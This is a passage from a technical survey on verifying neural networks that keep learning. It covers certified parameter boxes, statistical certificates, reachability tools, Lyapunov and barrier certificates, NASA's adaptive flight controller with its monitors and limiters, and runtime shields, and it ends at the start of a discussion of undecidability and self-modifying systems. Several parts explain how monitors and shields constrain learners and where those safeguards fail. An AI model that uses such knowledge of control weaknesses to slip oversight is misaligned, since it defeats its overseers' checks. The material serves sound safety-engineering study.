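### Several tasks at once

After each task, the learner computes a new box and keeps only its overlap with the earlier ones. This is easy for boxes because the overlap of two ranges runs from the larger of their lower limits to the smaller of their upper limits. Suppose a second task requires the example network to output at least 0.2 at x = 1. Then w must be at least −1.6, so the range shrinks from [−3, −1] to [−1.6, −1]. Every later value of w satisfies both requirements.

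If the second task required at least 0.55 at x = 1, w would have to be at least −0.9. Any w between −0.9 and −0.8 satisfies both tasks, but training could never reach such a value, because the certified range for the first task ends at −1.

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced nested boxes of this kind in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, with a method called InterContiNet. They note that finding the overlap of arbitrarily shaped regions is NP-hard, while finding the overlap of boxes is easy. The method is consistent with the hardness result because it solves a narrower problem and can miss a solution that exists, as in the example.

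InterContiNet gives each parameter a centre and a radius, and the resulting intervals form a box. It trains the centres as usual, then shrinks the radii until enough training examples keep their correct answer everywhere in the box. For the next task, a formula keeps the new centres and radii inside the old box, so the method needs no separate projection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise it for looking for any valid box rather than the largest, and report that its boxes often collapse to almost nothing.

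A box over parameters covers only the learned state it includes. Batch normalisation, a common component, rescales values using running statistics that change during training. Wołczyk and colleagues couldn't predict those statistics, so they left batch normalisation out of their networks.

### What a sample can prove

The definition concerns the average over everything the old task could produce, but the program only has a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. To certify an error rate of δ with confidence 1 − β from N examples, the bound computed on the sample must be at most

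> δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points. If the network provably answers 95% of the examples correctly for all parameters in the box, its guaranteed accuracy on the task is 93.5%. Smaller samples need a much larger correction. One variant of the method keeps a buffer of old examples and, when learning stalls, uses 200 per old task to compute a new box around the current parameters. At the same confidence, the correction for 200 examples is 10.7 points.

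The inequality applies only to a quantity that doesn't depend on the sample. For a box chosen without using the sample, interval bounds show which examples provably keep their right answer for every θ′ in the box. The share of examples that do is a single average, so one use of the inequality covers all the networks in the box, including those that later training selects using the same examples.

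The box must also be independent of the sample used to certify it, and the published procedure doesn't ensure this. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training, but their algorithm uses the same dataset for training and then for the box search, and it sets aside no further sample for the final certificate. The search widens the box until the examples it uses are about to fail, so the box suits those examples better than new ones. The certificates may still be close to the truth, but the stated confidence doesn't follow from the inequality.

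The program can easily fix this by searching for the box with one sample and certifying it with another that was not used in the search. To allow a later choice among ten saved boxes, it can certify each one at 99.9% confidence, which raises the correction for 10,000 examples from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points. The guarantee would still hold only for inputs that resemble the old task's, because it is an average over that distribution.

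InterContiNet's guarantee covers only the training examples and is not statistical. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that performance on new examples could change by more.

### Certified and measured accuracy

A network's accuracy after an update can be much higher than the minimum a box guarantees. In one InterContiNet experiment with pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. When the method was set to preserve at least 95% of that accuracy, the guaranteed minimum was about 90.5%. When it was set to preserve at least 5%, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but measured accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout. A low guaranteed minimum is therefore weak evidence that an update will do harm.

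Boxes also restrict learning, but a network trained with them isn't always less accurate than one trained without them, because the network without boxes loses accuracy on earlier tasks. The table shows InterContiNet's average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. In each collection, the network learned the classes two at a time.

| Data and setting | Ordinary training | InterContiNet | All data at once |
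|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Digits, same two answers in every task | 64.6% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits, all ten classes | 19.0% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, same two answers in every task | 69.2% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 15.6% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

With all ten classes, the network performs far worse than it would if it learned from all the data at once. The best uncertified method in the study scored 49.4% on the digits, so most of the shortfall there comes from learning in sequence rather than from the boxes.

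Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran similar tests, using a small network of two convolutional layers and one dense layer for the digits. When the network was given the task each image came from, all the methods learned the new digits and retained the old ones. In the other two settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the certified method was about as accurate as the uncertified ones. The paper plots its certified accuracies without listing them, but the plots show useful guarantees where InterContiNet's boxes had collapsed. On a pair of digit tasks, the certified method took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

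For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the first task and updated only its classification head on later tasks. When every task was to tell animals from vehicles, the network's measured accuracy was higher than that of the uncertified methods. Its certified accuracy was lower than their measured accuracy, as expected of a worst-case bound.

In the language-model experiments, existing models from OpenAI and other developers turned each text into a list of numbers. These models stayed fixed, and only a single linear layer on top could learn. The layer first learned to recognise hateful comments in one dataset, then trained on one of five others while staying inside its box. Its accuracy on the new data was sometimes a little lower than an uncertified method's, but the certificate guaranteed a substantial share of its accuracy on the first dataset. A test that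 moved from English to other languages had similar results.

A linear layer is the easiest case, because intervals give the exact range of each score for a given text. The bound is loose only because of averaging: it is computed with the worst θ′ for each text separately, although a network has just one θ′ at a time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could use such boxes to preserve a language model's alignment while customers fine-tune it. Their experiments are only weak evidence for this, since the boxes they tested contain no language-model parameters. The publisher would also need customers to apply the projection.

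### Why deep networks leave little room

Part of the difficulty would remain even with perfect bounds. In a chain of ten layers with one neuron each and all weights equal to 1, letting every weight vary by 1% can change the output by about 10%, because the changes multiply. A deeper network therefore needs tighter limits on how much each parameter can change to keep the change in its output within the same limit.

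The rest comes from loose bounds. A neuron that adds 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 turns an uncertainty of r in each input into 10r, because the interval must cover the case where all the errors add up. Independent errors would typically combine to about r, so after three such layers the interval is a thousand times as wide as the typical error.

An interval on a first-layer weight passes through all the later layers and widens at each one, whereas an interval on a last-layer weight affects the output directly. A search for the largest box therefore tends to give the last layers the widest intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen. That may be acceptable if they already extract suitable features, but a network that needs new features for a new task can't learn them.

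Tighter bounds would help, but they require more computation. Linear bounds are also harder to compute here than in ordinary verification, because θ and the previous layer's values are both uncertain, so every layer multiplies two varying quantities. The same kind of multiplication makes attention difficult to verify.

### A guarantee for every state

The sampling problem disappears if the program can list every situation in which the property could fail. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The method needs a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action and requires the policy, the network that picks actions, to prefer a safe action in each one.

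The preferred action again changes in jumps, so the program works with the probabilities that the policy assigns. Suppose k actions are safe in some state and their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1). Then at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. With three safe actions out of four, a total above 75% is enough. Interval bounds over the parameters then yield a box in which this condition holds for every listed state. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy, and projection keeps its parameters inside the box.

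The agent crosses a frozen lake on a 4-by-4 grid and then trains on a second map with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs. The second method penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task, but sets no hard limit on those changes.

| Method | Dangerous states with a safe choice, old map | Episodes without a fall, old map | Reward, old map | Reward, new map |
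|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty on changes | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

This is a convincing result for a small problem. All three methods solved the new map, but only the certified one remained safe on the old map. In a second game, with poisoned apples to avoid, the certified agent also made a safe choice in every dangerous state, while the other methods did so in 93% of them. On an 8-by-8 lake, its performance on the new map was slightly lower.

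The proof requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its most probable action. An agent that samples actions according to their probabilities could still choose an unsafe one. The rule must also be correct for the old map, though the program doesn't need a complete model of how the game works.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only the old map, so the agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns the second map, or afterwards. The guarantee also covers only the stated property. In the apple game, the certified agent remained safe, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that the box may contain no policy that solves the new task. Every safe parameter region has these limitations. The specification has to exist before the update, and if the environment changes and makes it wrong, the projection will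 keep enforcing it.

### Keeping the neurons in range

A learner could also leave the parameters free and constrain what the neurons compute. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, save an interval for every neuron when they verify a network. The intervals form a certificate that a program can check layer by layer, as in Cheng and Yan's method. Retraining then proceeds in four steps:

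1. Sample a few inputs from the specification's input set, label them with the old network, and add them to the new training data.
2. Add a penalty to the loss whenever a neuron leaves its saved interval.
3. Check the certificate, and verify the property again if the check fails.
4. If the property still fails, adjust the constants added at individual neurons until their values fit the intervals again.

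The fourth step uses the certificate to repair the network, though this doesn't always work directly. In one ACAS Xu network, retraining broke the third property, and no choice of constants could satisfy the old output intervals. A logic solver showed that these intervals were stricter than necessary, because the proof only required one advisory's score to stay at least 0.288 above the forbidden advisory's score. The program could then widen two of the intervals and find constants that restored the property. The network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

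Ordinary retraining broke the property in 5 of 42 ACAS Xu networks, all 50 robustness properties of two image classifiers, and none of the ten fairness properties of a network that predicts income. The image classifiers had to learn five new classes, which added five alternatives to each old label. Pham and Sun's full method preserved all of these properties.

Unlike a parameter box, this method guarantees nothing before training starts. Every certificate that survives the repair is provably valid, but the algorithm drops any it can't restore. In exchange, the parameters can move much further, because changes in different weights may cancel out as long as each neuron stays in range. The method suits a developer who can check each version before release but wants the check to succeed more often.

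### Limiting the data instead of the update

Boxes work for any data because the projection discards the part of any update that would move the parameters outside them. Another approach leaves the training rule unchanged and computes every parameter value that training could reach, which requires an assumption about the data.

The one-parameter network max(0, θx) from the first section shows how. It starts at θ = 0.9 and meets its specification as long as θ is at most 1. Suppose it trains repeatedly on the input 0.5 with the target 0.45, which it already fits, but an attacker can alter the target by up to 0.05 each time. One step gives

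> θ′ = θ − 0.1·(0.5·θ − t) = 0.95·θ + 0.1·t, with t from 0.4 to 0.5

If θ is at most 1, then θ′ is at most 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. The property therefore holds after any number of steps, without a projection. If the attacker can alter the target by 0.1, θ can exceed 1 at the 14th step.

How the program computes the bound matters as much as the attack. The formula's first form contains θ twice, and plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent, so the computed range grows at every step. Even for the weaker attack, the proof would cover only 14 steps, although the property holds forever. Proofs about long training runs need bounds that track such dependencies.

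*Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats training as a dynamical system whose state is the parameter vector. It allows for randomness in training and looks for the largest change to the data at which accuracy stays above a threshold with a certified probability. This is useful for determining how much tampering a planned training run can withstand. It is less helpful for a network that learns from whatever it encounters, because new experience is not a small change to an existing dataset.

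### Keeping the released file

Some guarantees hold for enormous networks because they concern something other than good behaviour. To save memory, developers often store each weight of a language model as a 4-bit code for one of 16 values on a shared scale. All the numbers that round to the same code form an interval, or cell. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model while keeping every weight inside its cell, so rounding the updated weights on the original scale reproduces the released 4-bit file exactly.

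The cells together form a box, and a formula keeps the weights inside it during training, much as in InterContiNet. The method works on a model with 24 billion constrained weights because it doesn't require bounds on the model's outputs. A program can compare every code with the original. In two long runs, this check found one weight in 1.4 billion that had left its cell after the sixth update, when training had pushed the formula to its limits.

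On published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. But each task leaves less room for later updates. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, every update left 78% to 85% of the previous room, so the model can absorb in total about two to three times what it learns in the first task. Rounding the current weights to new codes restores the room but also produces a new file.

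Liu and colleagues say that the tests a developer ran on the released model don't carry over to the updated one. A model that stays in the box can still fail to work. One failed training run, projected into the cells, had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 2.1 million, compared with between 11 and 29 for a released model. Even in a successful sequence of six tasks, the score on one standard test of common sense fell by 13.7 points. The operator can return to the tested version at any time by removing the update, which is valuable after a failure but doesn't prevent one.

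### Checking each prediction

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, leave the old network frozen and check a learned correction every time the system makes predictions. The correction changes values inside the network, and a separate checker bounds how much the rest of the network could amplify the change. If the check fails, the system uses the old network's output. If it succeeds, every class keeps at least a fixed share of its old probability:

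> new probability ≥ e^(−H) × old probability

H is a limit that the operator sets. With H = 0.1, a class that the old network gave 90% probability keeps at least 81%. This limit applies to every class, including the correct one, so the loss on any example can rise by at most H. With two classes, the predicted label can change only if the old network gave that label less than about 55%.

The check requires neither a trusted training method nor the right answers. The tests mainly used networks that classify scientific papers using the citations between them. The average loss fell by 0.0065 per call, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.65% in the probability of the right answer. Each call took 1.42 times as long as with the old network alone.

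A system can guarantee the same floor without analysing the network, by running the old and new models side by side and mixing their outputs. If the old model has a weight of e^(−H), or about 90% for H = 0.1, the mixture always satisfies the inequality, however large the models are. A correction that acts only on the output, subject to the same floor, reduced the loss by 0.0056 at 1.25 times the old running time, so analysing the network's interior adds only a little.

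The floor also limits how far an update can correct the old network's mistakes, because it keeps the probability of a wrong answer from falling too far. New mistakes are still possible. With H = 0.1, a class that the old network gave zero probability could receive up to 9.5%, which may be too much if that class stands for a dangerous action.

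## Can the whole control loop be proved safe while the learner inside it changes?

A machine can still end up in a collision even if each output of the network controlling it is proved acceptable on its own, because the result also depends on how the surroundings respond. A safety proof for the closed loop therefore needs an *environment model*, the equations that the surroundings are assumed to obey. Such a proof is hard even when the network is fixed.

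### Following every possible path

A *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in at a given time. A verifier computes one such set after another:

1. Take the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using the methods for fixed networks.
3. Use the environment model to find a set that contains every state the system could reach before the network acts again.
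4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, and return to step 2 with the new set.

Each set is usually somewhat too large, and the next calculation starts from the oversized set, so the excess can build up. Suppose x is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and the controller corrects half of it at every step:

> next x = x + u, with u = −0.5·x

From any start between −1 and 1, the vehicle is within 0.001 of the centre after ten steps. Plain interval arithmetic doesn't track how u depends on x, so it adds [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one step. After ten steps, its bounds on x are −58 and 58.

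Linear bounds keep the dependence and would be exact here. For a real network, they might leave u uncertain by 0.05 in either direction. The half-width w of the set then becomes 0.5·w + 0.05 at each step and settles at 0.1, because the loop halves the old error each time while the verifier adds only 0.05. If the controller only kept deviations from growing, without shrinking them, the errors would add up to 25 after 500 steps.

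### What current tools can prove about a fixed controller

The best public comparison of tools for control loops that contain neural networks is an annual "friendly competition". The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmarks.

One benchmark is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it picks an acceleration from its own speed, the distance to the car in front, the relative speed and two settings. The car in front suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 seconds the gap must stay at or above

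> 10 + 1.4 × own speed

which is about 52 metres at the starting speed of 30 metres per second. All four tools proved this, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

The result is modest because the initial gap is at least 79 metres. Under the benchmark's own equations, a car that ignored the braking of the car ahead and held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 metres after 5 seconds, and would break the rule only after about 6.5 seconds. The proof rules out a network that accelerates wildly, but it gives little evidence about whether the network brakes well.

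The table shows all 12 benchmarks. "Violated" means the tool found a path that breaks the specification, which also settles the question. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Cart with rotating weight (3 controllers) | 3 proved | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved |
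| Unicycle | proved | proved | proved | – |
| Vertical collision avoidance (8 cases) | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | – |
| Single pendulum | proved | proved | proved | violated |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 violated, 1 open | 1 proved, 1 violated | 1 proved, 1 violated | – |
| Airplane | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Attitude control | proved | proved | proved | unclear |
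| Quadrotor | proved | proved | open | – |
| Spacecraft docking | open | – | open | – |
| Navigation (2 controllers) | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved, 1 open | 1 proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | open | open | – | – |

The report lists immrax's attitude control result inconsistently, as a violation in one place and a proof in another. The pendulum results differ because immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously, while the other tools let it act every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. The same network on the same pendulum is safe under one assumption and unsafe under the other, so a proof about the loop also depends on timing.

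No tool fully solved the pole or the docking problem. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the excess builds up over those 500 steps. CORA succeeded on the pole only after shrinking every range of starting values to 40% of its length. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to an unusual, curved speed limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" while simulated flights remain stable, and the speed limit is part of the specification, which doesn't affect the size of the set.

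Splitting the starting set helps but takes more computing time. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor property by dividing the set into 1,024 parts, which took 58 minutes, while CORA needed 33 seconds. The training method matters even more. CORA needed 412 seconds for a navigation controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds for one trained with set-based training.

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, and the outcomes barely changed from 2025. For controllers of this size, a developer could often rerun the proof after each update. But every proof covers only a few seconds from a stated set of starting states, and a learner that adapts during use may change before the proof is finished.

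### Certificates without a time limit

A *barrier function* proves safety for all time without computing reachable sets. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B is still at most 0 after the next step.

The system starts on the safe side of the barrier, and no step crosses it. For the vehicle in its lane, B(x) = x² − 1 proves that x never leaves [−1, 1], because each step divides x² by four.

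A *Lyapunov function* V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at its target state. V is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the example, V(x) = x² works.

For complicated systems, a developer can train a second network to serve as B or V, then use a verifier to check that the conditions hold at every state in a region. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, the developer adds that state to the training data and repeats the process. The spacecraft docking certificate that Elsaleh and colleagues used to test their conflict store came from such a loop.

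A change in the controller or the surroundings can invalidate the last condition, because it refers to the next step. If the controller applies u = −k·x, the next x is (1 − k)·x, and the barrier holds for any k from 0 to 2. If training moves k to 2.1, the vehicle overshoots and its deviation grows by 10% per step. A fault that reverses the steering also makes the deviation grow, even if the network is unchanged. With k still at 0.5, the next x is then 1.5·x.

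A certificate can also fail while the system remains stable. Suppose a system has two state variables, p and q, whose next values are p = 2q and q = 0. Both variables are zero after two steps, but the certificate V = p² + q² rises from 1 to 4 when the system starts at p = 0, q = 1. V = p² + 5q² would work. A failed check after an update may therefore mean that the loop is unsafe or only that it needs a new certificate, and finding one can take another round of training.

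### Including the learner in the proof

The learning rule can itself be part of the environment model, with the parameters as extra state variables. Suppose a deviation x grows at an unknown rate a, and the controller has one weight w that it adjusts as it goes:

> rate of change of x = a·x − w·x
>
> rate of change of w = γ·x²

The weight rises as long as there is a deviation, and γ sets the speed of learning. Now take

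> V = x² + (w − a − 1)²/γ

The rate of change of V is 2x²(a − w) + 2x²(w − a − 1), which simplifies to −2x². V therefore never increases, so x and w both stay bounded, whatever a is and however w changes. The proof requires a to be fixed, but its value can be unknown.

A bounded state can still exceed a safety limit. If a = 3, γ = 1, x starts at 1 and w at 0, then V starts at 17 and the proof guarantees only that x stays below about 4.1. When the system runs, x rises to 3.2 before the learner brings it back down, which would violate a safety limit of 2. Learning a hundred times faster lowers the guaranteed bound to 1.08, but a fast learner also reacts to noise and vibrations that the equations leave out. *Bounding set calculation for neural network-based output feedback adaptive control systems* treats the size of the bound as critical for systems that must meet certification standards.

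Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, derive the learning rule for a neural flight controller from a Lyapunov analysis of this kind. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, automates the search for the certificate. Tiwari writes the aircraft, the controller and the network's weight updates as one system of differential equations, fixes the general form of V, and has a program solve for its coefficients. The program can also search for assumptions under which the guarantee holds. The proof covers the network while it learns, but the network is a weighted sum of fixed functions. Tiwari warns that even models with five variables can be too much for automated tools, so a similar proof for a deep network with millions of changing parameters is a remote prospect.

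### A fighter aircraft that learned in flight

NASA faced this problem with its Intelligent Flight Control System, which was meant to help pilots land a damaged plane by having a neural network learn to compensate for the damage. Adaptive control already had a bad reputation, and research on it had declined after the experimental X-15 crashed in 1967. An earlier version of NASA's system, with a network trained beforehand, flew on a modified F-15 in 1999. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 the network learned in real time during flight, while software simulated failures.

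Larson, Burken and colleagues write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that a Lyapunov proof bounds both the controller's weights and the aircraft's deviation from the desired motion. Yet Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, report that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive". The network also ran on a single computer with no backup, and a fault there could send any command, regardless of what was proved about the learning rule.

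The engineers therefore limited what the network could do. The conventional controller ran on four redundant computers, which also checked the network's commands and could switch the network off. Their first safety monitor switched it off when the aircraft exceeded a limit on acceleration. In a simulation of a sudden, sustained pitch-up command, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

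The replacement was a *floating limiter*, a window that follows the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. At the edge, it can change only slowly, and the network receives a signal to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. In the same simulation, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

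Larson and colleagues validated the limiter by testing. They simulated demanding manoeuvres and inserted a worst-case command at half-second intervals, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. They aimed to keep the load on the airframe below 80% of its design limit. The floating limiter switched the network off in 14 cases.

The aircraft stayed within its limits, but it is less clear whether learning helped. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe formation flights with one half of the movable tail frozen in place. The network generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency to oscillate in roll. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), one pilot rated roll control at 7 in two of three cases with the network on, after rating the same failures at 3 or 4 with it off.

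According to later analysis, a larger value for one of the network's weights would have restored the roll response. The network never learned that value because the engineers had set it to ignore small errors so that it wouldn't adapt constantly. The pilots adapted well without any network. One pilot's rating of the frozen tail improved from 5 to 3 on the second attempt.

Other researchers on the programme built tools to monitor the network as it learned. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues compute a Lyapunov function during flight to check whether the network is settling, and combine it with a detector for unfamiliar data. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues calculate a confidence interval around the network's output. In their simulation, the interval widened sharply after a failure and narrowed as the network adapted. These tools can show a pilot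 when to distrust the network, but they don't prove that it will behave safely.

### Leaving the learner out of the proof

NASA's safety case didn't depend on what the network had learned. A *shield* applies the same idea with a proof. It is a separate component that checks each action and replaces any that could lead to a violation.

Consider a car at speed v, a distance d from an obstacle. It can accelerate at up to A or brake at B, and it decides every T seconds. The proof rests on one condition:

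> d ≥ v²/(2B)

The right-hand side is the stopping distance, so the car can still stop in time. Braking preserves the condition, because the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The shield permits acceleration only if the condition will still hold T seconds later:

> d ≥ v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B)

With v = 20 metres per second, A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.1, this comes to 42.8 metres. At 45 metres the learner may accelerate. At 42 metres the shield brakes, whatever the learner wants. The resulting theorem has the form:

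> If the condition holds at the start, the environment matches the model, and the shield filters every action, then the car never hits the obstacle, for any learner.

The proof is by induction over the steps. The network, its parameters and its training data don't appear in the proof, so they can change in any way at any time without invalidating it. A shield restricts only the action, whereas certified parameter boxes, such as SAFEADAPT's, restrict θ. A network with a trillion parameters is no harder to shield than one with ten if both act through the same few controls.

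The *Simplex* architecture, an older design from control engineering, switches between whole controllers. An unverified controller flies the aircraft until its state approaches the edge of the region from which a simpler, verified controller can recover, and then the verified controller takes over. That edge is hard to locate. NASA's first monitor was structured like a Simplex switch, but it switched after the aircraft had built up too much momentum to recover in time.

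The program that runs can still differ from the shield that was proved safe on paper. ModelPlex, an algorithm in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the runtime checks from the proof. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses both kinds of check it produces. A *controller monitor* tests whether the proof covers a proposed action. A *model monitor* tests whether the last observed change fits the environment model. If the car brakes fully for 0.1 seconds and slows by only 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.5, the model monitor fails, because the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed. The warning may come too late, since a car travelling at 20 metres per second with these brakes needs 67 metres to stop, and the shield may have let it come within 43 metres of an obstacle.

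### Several candidate environments

Fulton and Platzer deal with this by starting from a set of possible models instead of one. Each model consists of equations for the environment, a control program, a safety property and a proof that the program keeps the system safe under those equations.

Writing every proof by hand would be slow, so they introduce *verification-preserving model updates*. Each update takes a model and its proof and produces a changed model with a new proof. Their library can replace an unknown constant with a measured value, tighten worst-case bounds, add a disturbance to the equations, or turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Another update learns linear equations from recorded data and constructs a controller and a proof for them.

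These updates run mostly at design time. In use, the system repeats three steps:

1. Remove every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last observed change.
2. Find the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. Let the learner choose among those actions, and observe the result.

Suppose the car's braking deceleration is 3, 5 or 8 metres per second squared, but the shield doesn't yet know which. At 20 metres per second the stopping distances are 67, 40 and 25 metres, so the car must at first keep a distance of at least 67 metres. If briefly touching the brakes slows the car by 0.5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds, the deceleration must be 5, and 40 metres is then enough. Learning about the environment makes the shield less restrictive, and the proof holds throughout.

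The safety theorem requires one of the candidates to be accurate. An accurate model never conflicts with an observation, so the system never removes it, and every permitted action is safe under it. The theorem also requires that some action is always safe under all remaining candidates. This can fail if the candidates disagree too much. For example, a car has no permitted action left if it must brake for an obstacle ahead under one model but must not brake under another because of a truck behind it.

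An active version of the method prefers actions that will rule out candidate models. If every wrong model can be exposed in every state by some safe action, the probability that a wrong model survives tends to zero. Choosing experiments greedily isn't enough in general. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, x changes at a rate of 0, 5 or x, and the system can set x to 1 only at the start. If it sets x to 0 instead, it eliminates the rate of 5 at once, but it can never distinguish the other two because both stay at 0 forever.

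In the main experiment, a car follows another while an unknown factor multiplies their relative acceleration. The factor can change only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than the same researchers' earlier single-model method. It also earned more reward. In a second simulation, a car crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. The system restores all the candidates at the start of each subtask, since what it learned about the other car doesn't apply to the pedestrian.

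The experiments confirm that the method works when one of the listed candidates correctly describes the environment, which the researchers could arrange in a simulation. The theorem does not cover environments that no candidate describes.

### Shields that keep adjusting

A finite list suits a choice between dry and icy roads, but braking strength varies continuously. A shield can also estimate it from measurements. Suppose 25 brake tests average 5 metres per second squared, with random errors of typically 0.5. With 99.9% confidence, the true value is at least 4.69. Using that figure, the shield calculates a stopping distance of 43 metres, instead of the 40 metres given by the average.

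A shield that repeats this calculation has to account for the combined chance of error. Over 1,000 updates, a 0.1% chance of error in each could add up to 100%. Allowing each update only a thousandth of that chance keeps the total at 0.1% and raises the stopping distance only to 44 metres. But the calculation assumes that the brakes were equally good in all 25 tests. If their deceleration can fall by up to 0.1 metres per second squared every second, the shield has to subtract that loss from its estimate until the next test. Some limit on how fast the environment can change has to come from outside the data.

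Jansen and co-workers, whose method Fulton and Platzer discuss, propose adapting a shield when it is too restrictive for the system to make progress. That is a weaker reason to relax it, because a shield that blocks the task may be badly tuned, or the task may be dangerous.

### Proofs of the shield's own code

The theorem about a shield assumes that the shield's program is correct. Fulton and Platzer translated their monitors into Python by hand, which could introduce mistakes, although they point to a verified compiler that could avoid this. Proving ordinary code correct used to take experts years, but AI systems can now write many of these machine-checkable proofs, which greatly reduces the work.

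A shield is a good target for this kind of work because it is short and has a precise specification. Making proofs easier to write does little for the network inside the loop, where the obstacles are the number of cases and the looseness of the bounds. A proof about code also cannot establish how well the brakes work.

### What a shield costs and what it can't express

A shield must guard against the worst case its model allows, so it gives up performance whenever actual conditions are better. If the brakes can manage 8 metres per second squared but the model guarantees only 3, the car keeps a gap of 67 metres when 25 would be enough. On a busy road, other cars would move into the gap, and the shield would keep slowing the car down.

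Safeguards can disable the learner when it is most needed. In some of NASA's simulations, the floating limiter switched the network off almost as soon as it engaged, typically during the most severe simulated failures, which the network was there to handle. Shielding also affects what the system learns. A learner that never experiences the consequences of a bad action may keep proposing it, and can become dependent on a shield that someone may later remove.

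Shields suit properties of the form "this never happens", where the current state and the model are enough to tell whether an action is still safe. They don't suit "the car eventually arrives", because a car that brakes forever satisfies every shield in this section, and no finite observation proves that it will never arrive. With a deadline, a shield could enforce arrival, but only if the backup controller can drive the whole route itself.

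Other requirements have no usable formula. NASA's limiter kept accelerations within bounds but didn't prevent a roll oscillation that the pilot struggled with, because ease of flying wasn't among its limits. A shield also depends on accurate measurements. If a camera and a second neural network supply the distance d, the shield will let the car accelerate towards a pedestrian whom that network has missed. The proof then needs a guarantee about the vision network, which may also be learning.

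## Do undecidability theorems rule out verifying self-modifying systems?

A shield leaves the learner out of the proof, so it works even for a learner that rewrites its own program. Several researchers have used classic theorems about the limits of algorithms to argue that any deeper guarantee about such a program is impossible, however fast computers become. But most of these theorems show only that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program, which leaves more room for verification than some of these researchers conclude.

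### Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about this program either way.

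Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the early 1950s to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Let P be a property of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have P and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has P. This applies to "never opens the valve" but not to "has fewer than 1,000 lines", which concerns only the code.

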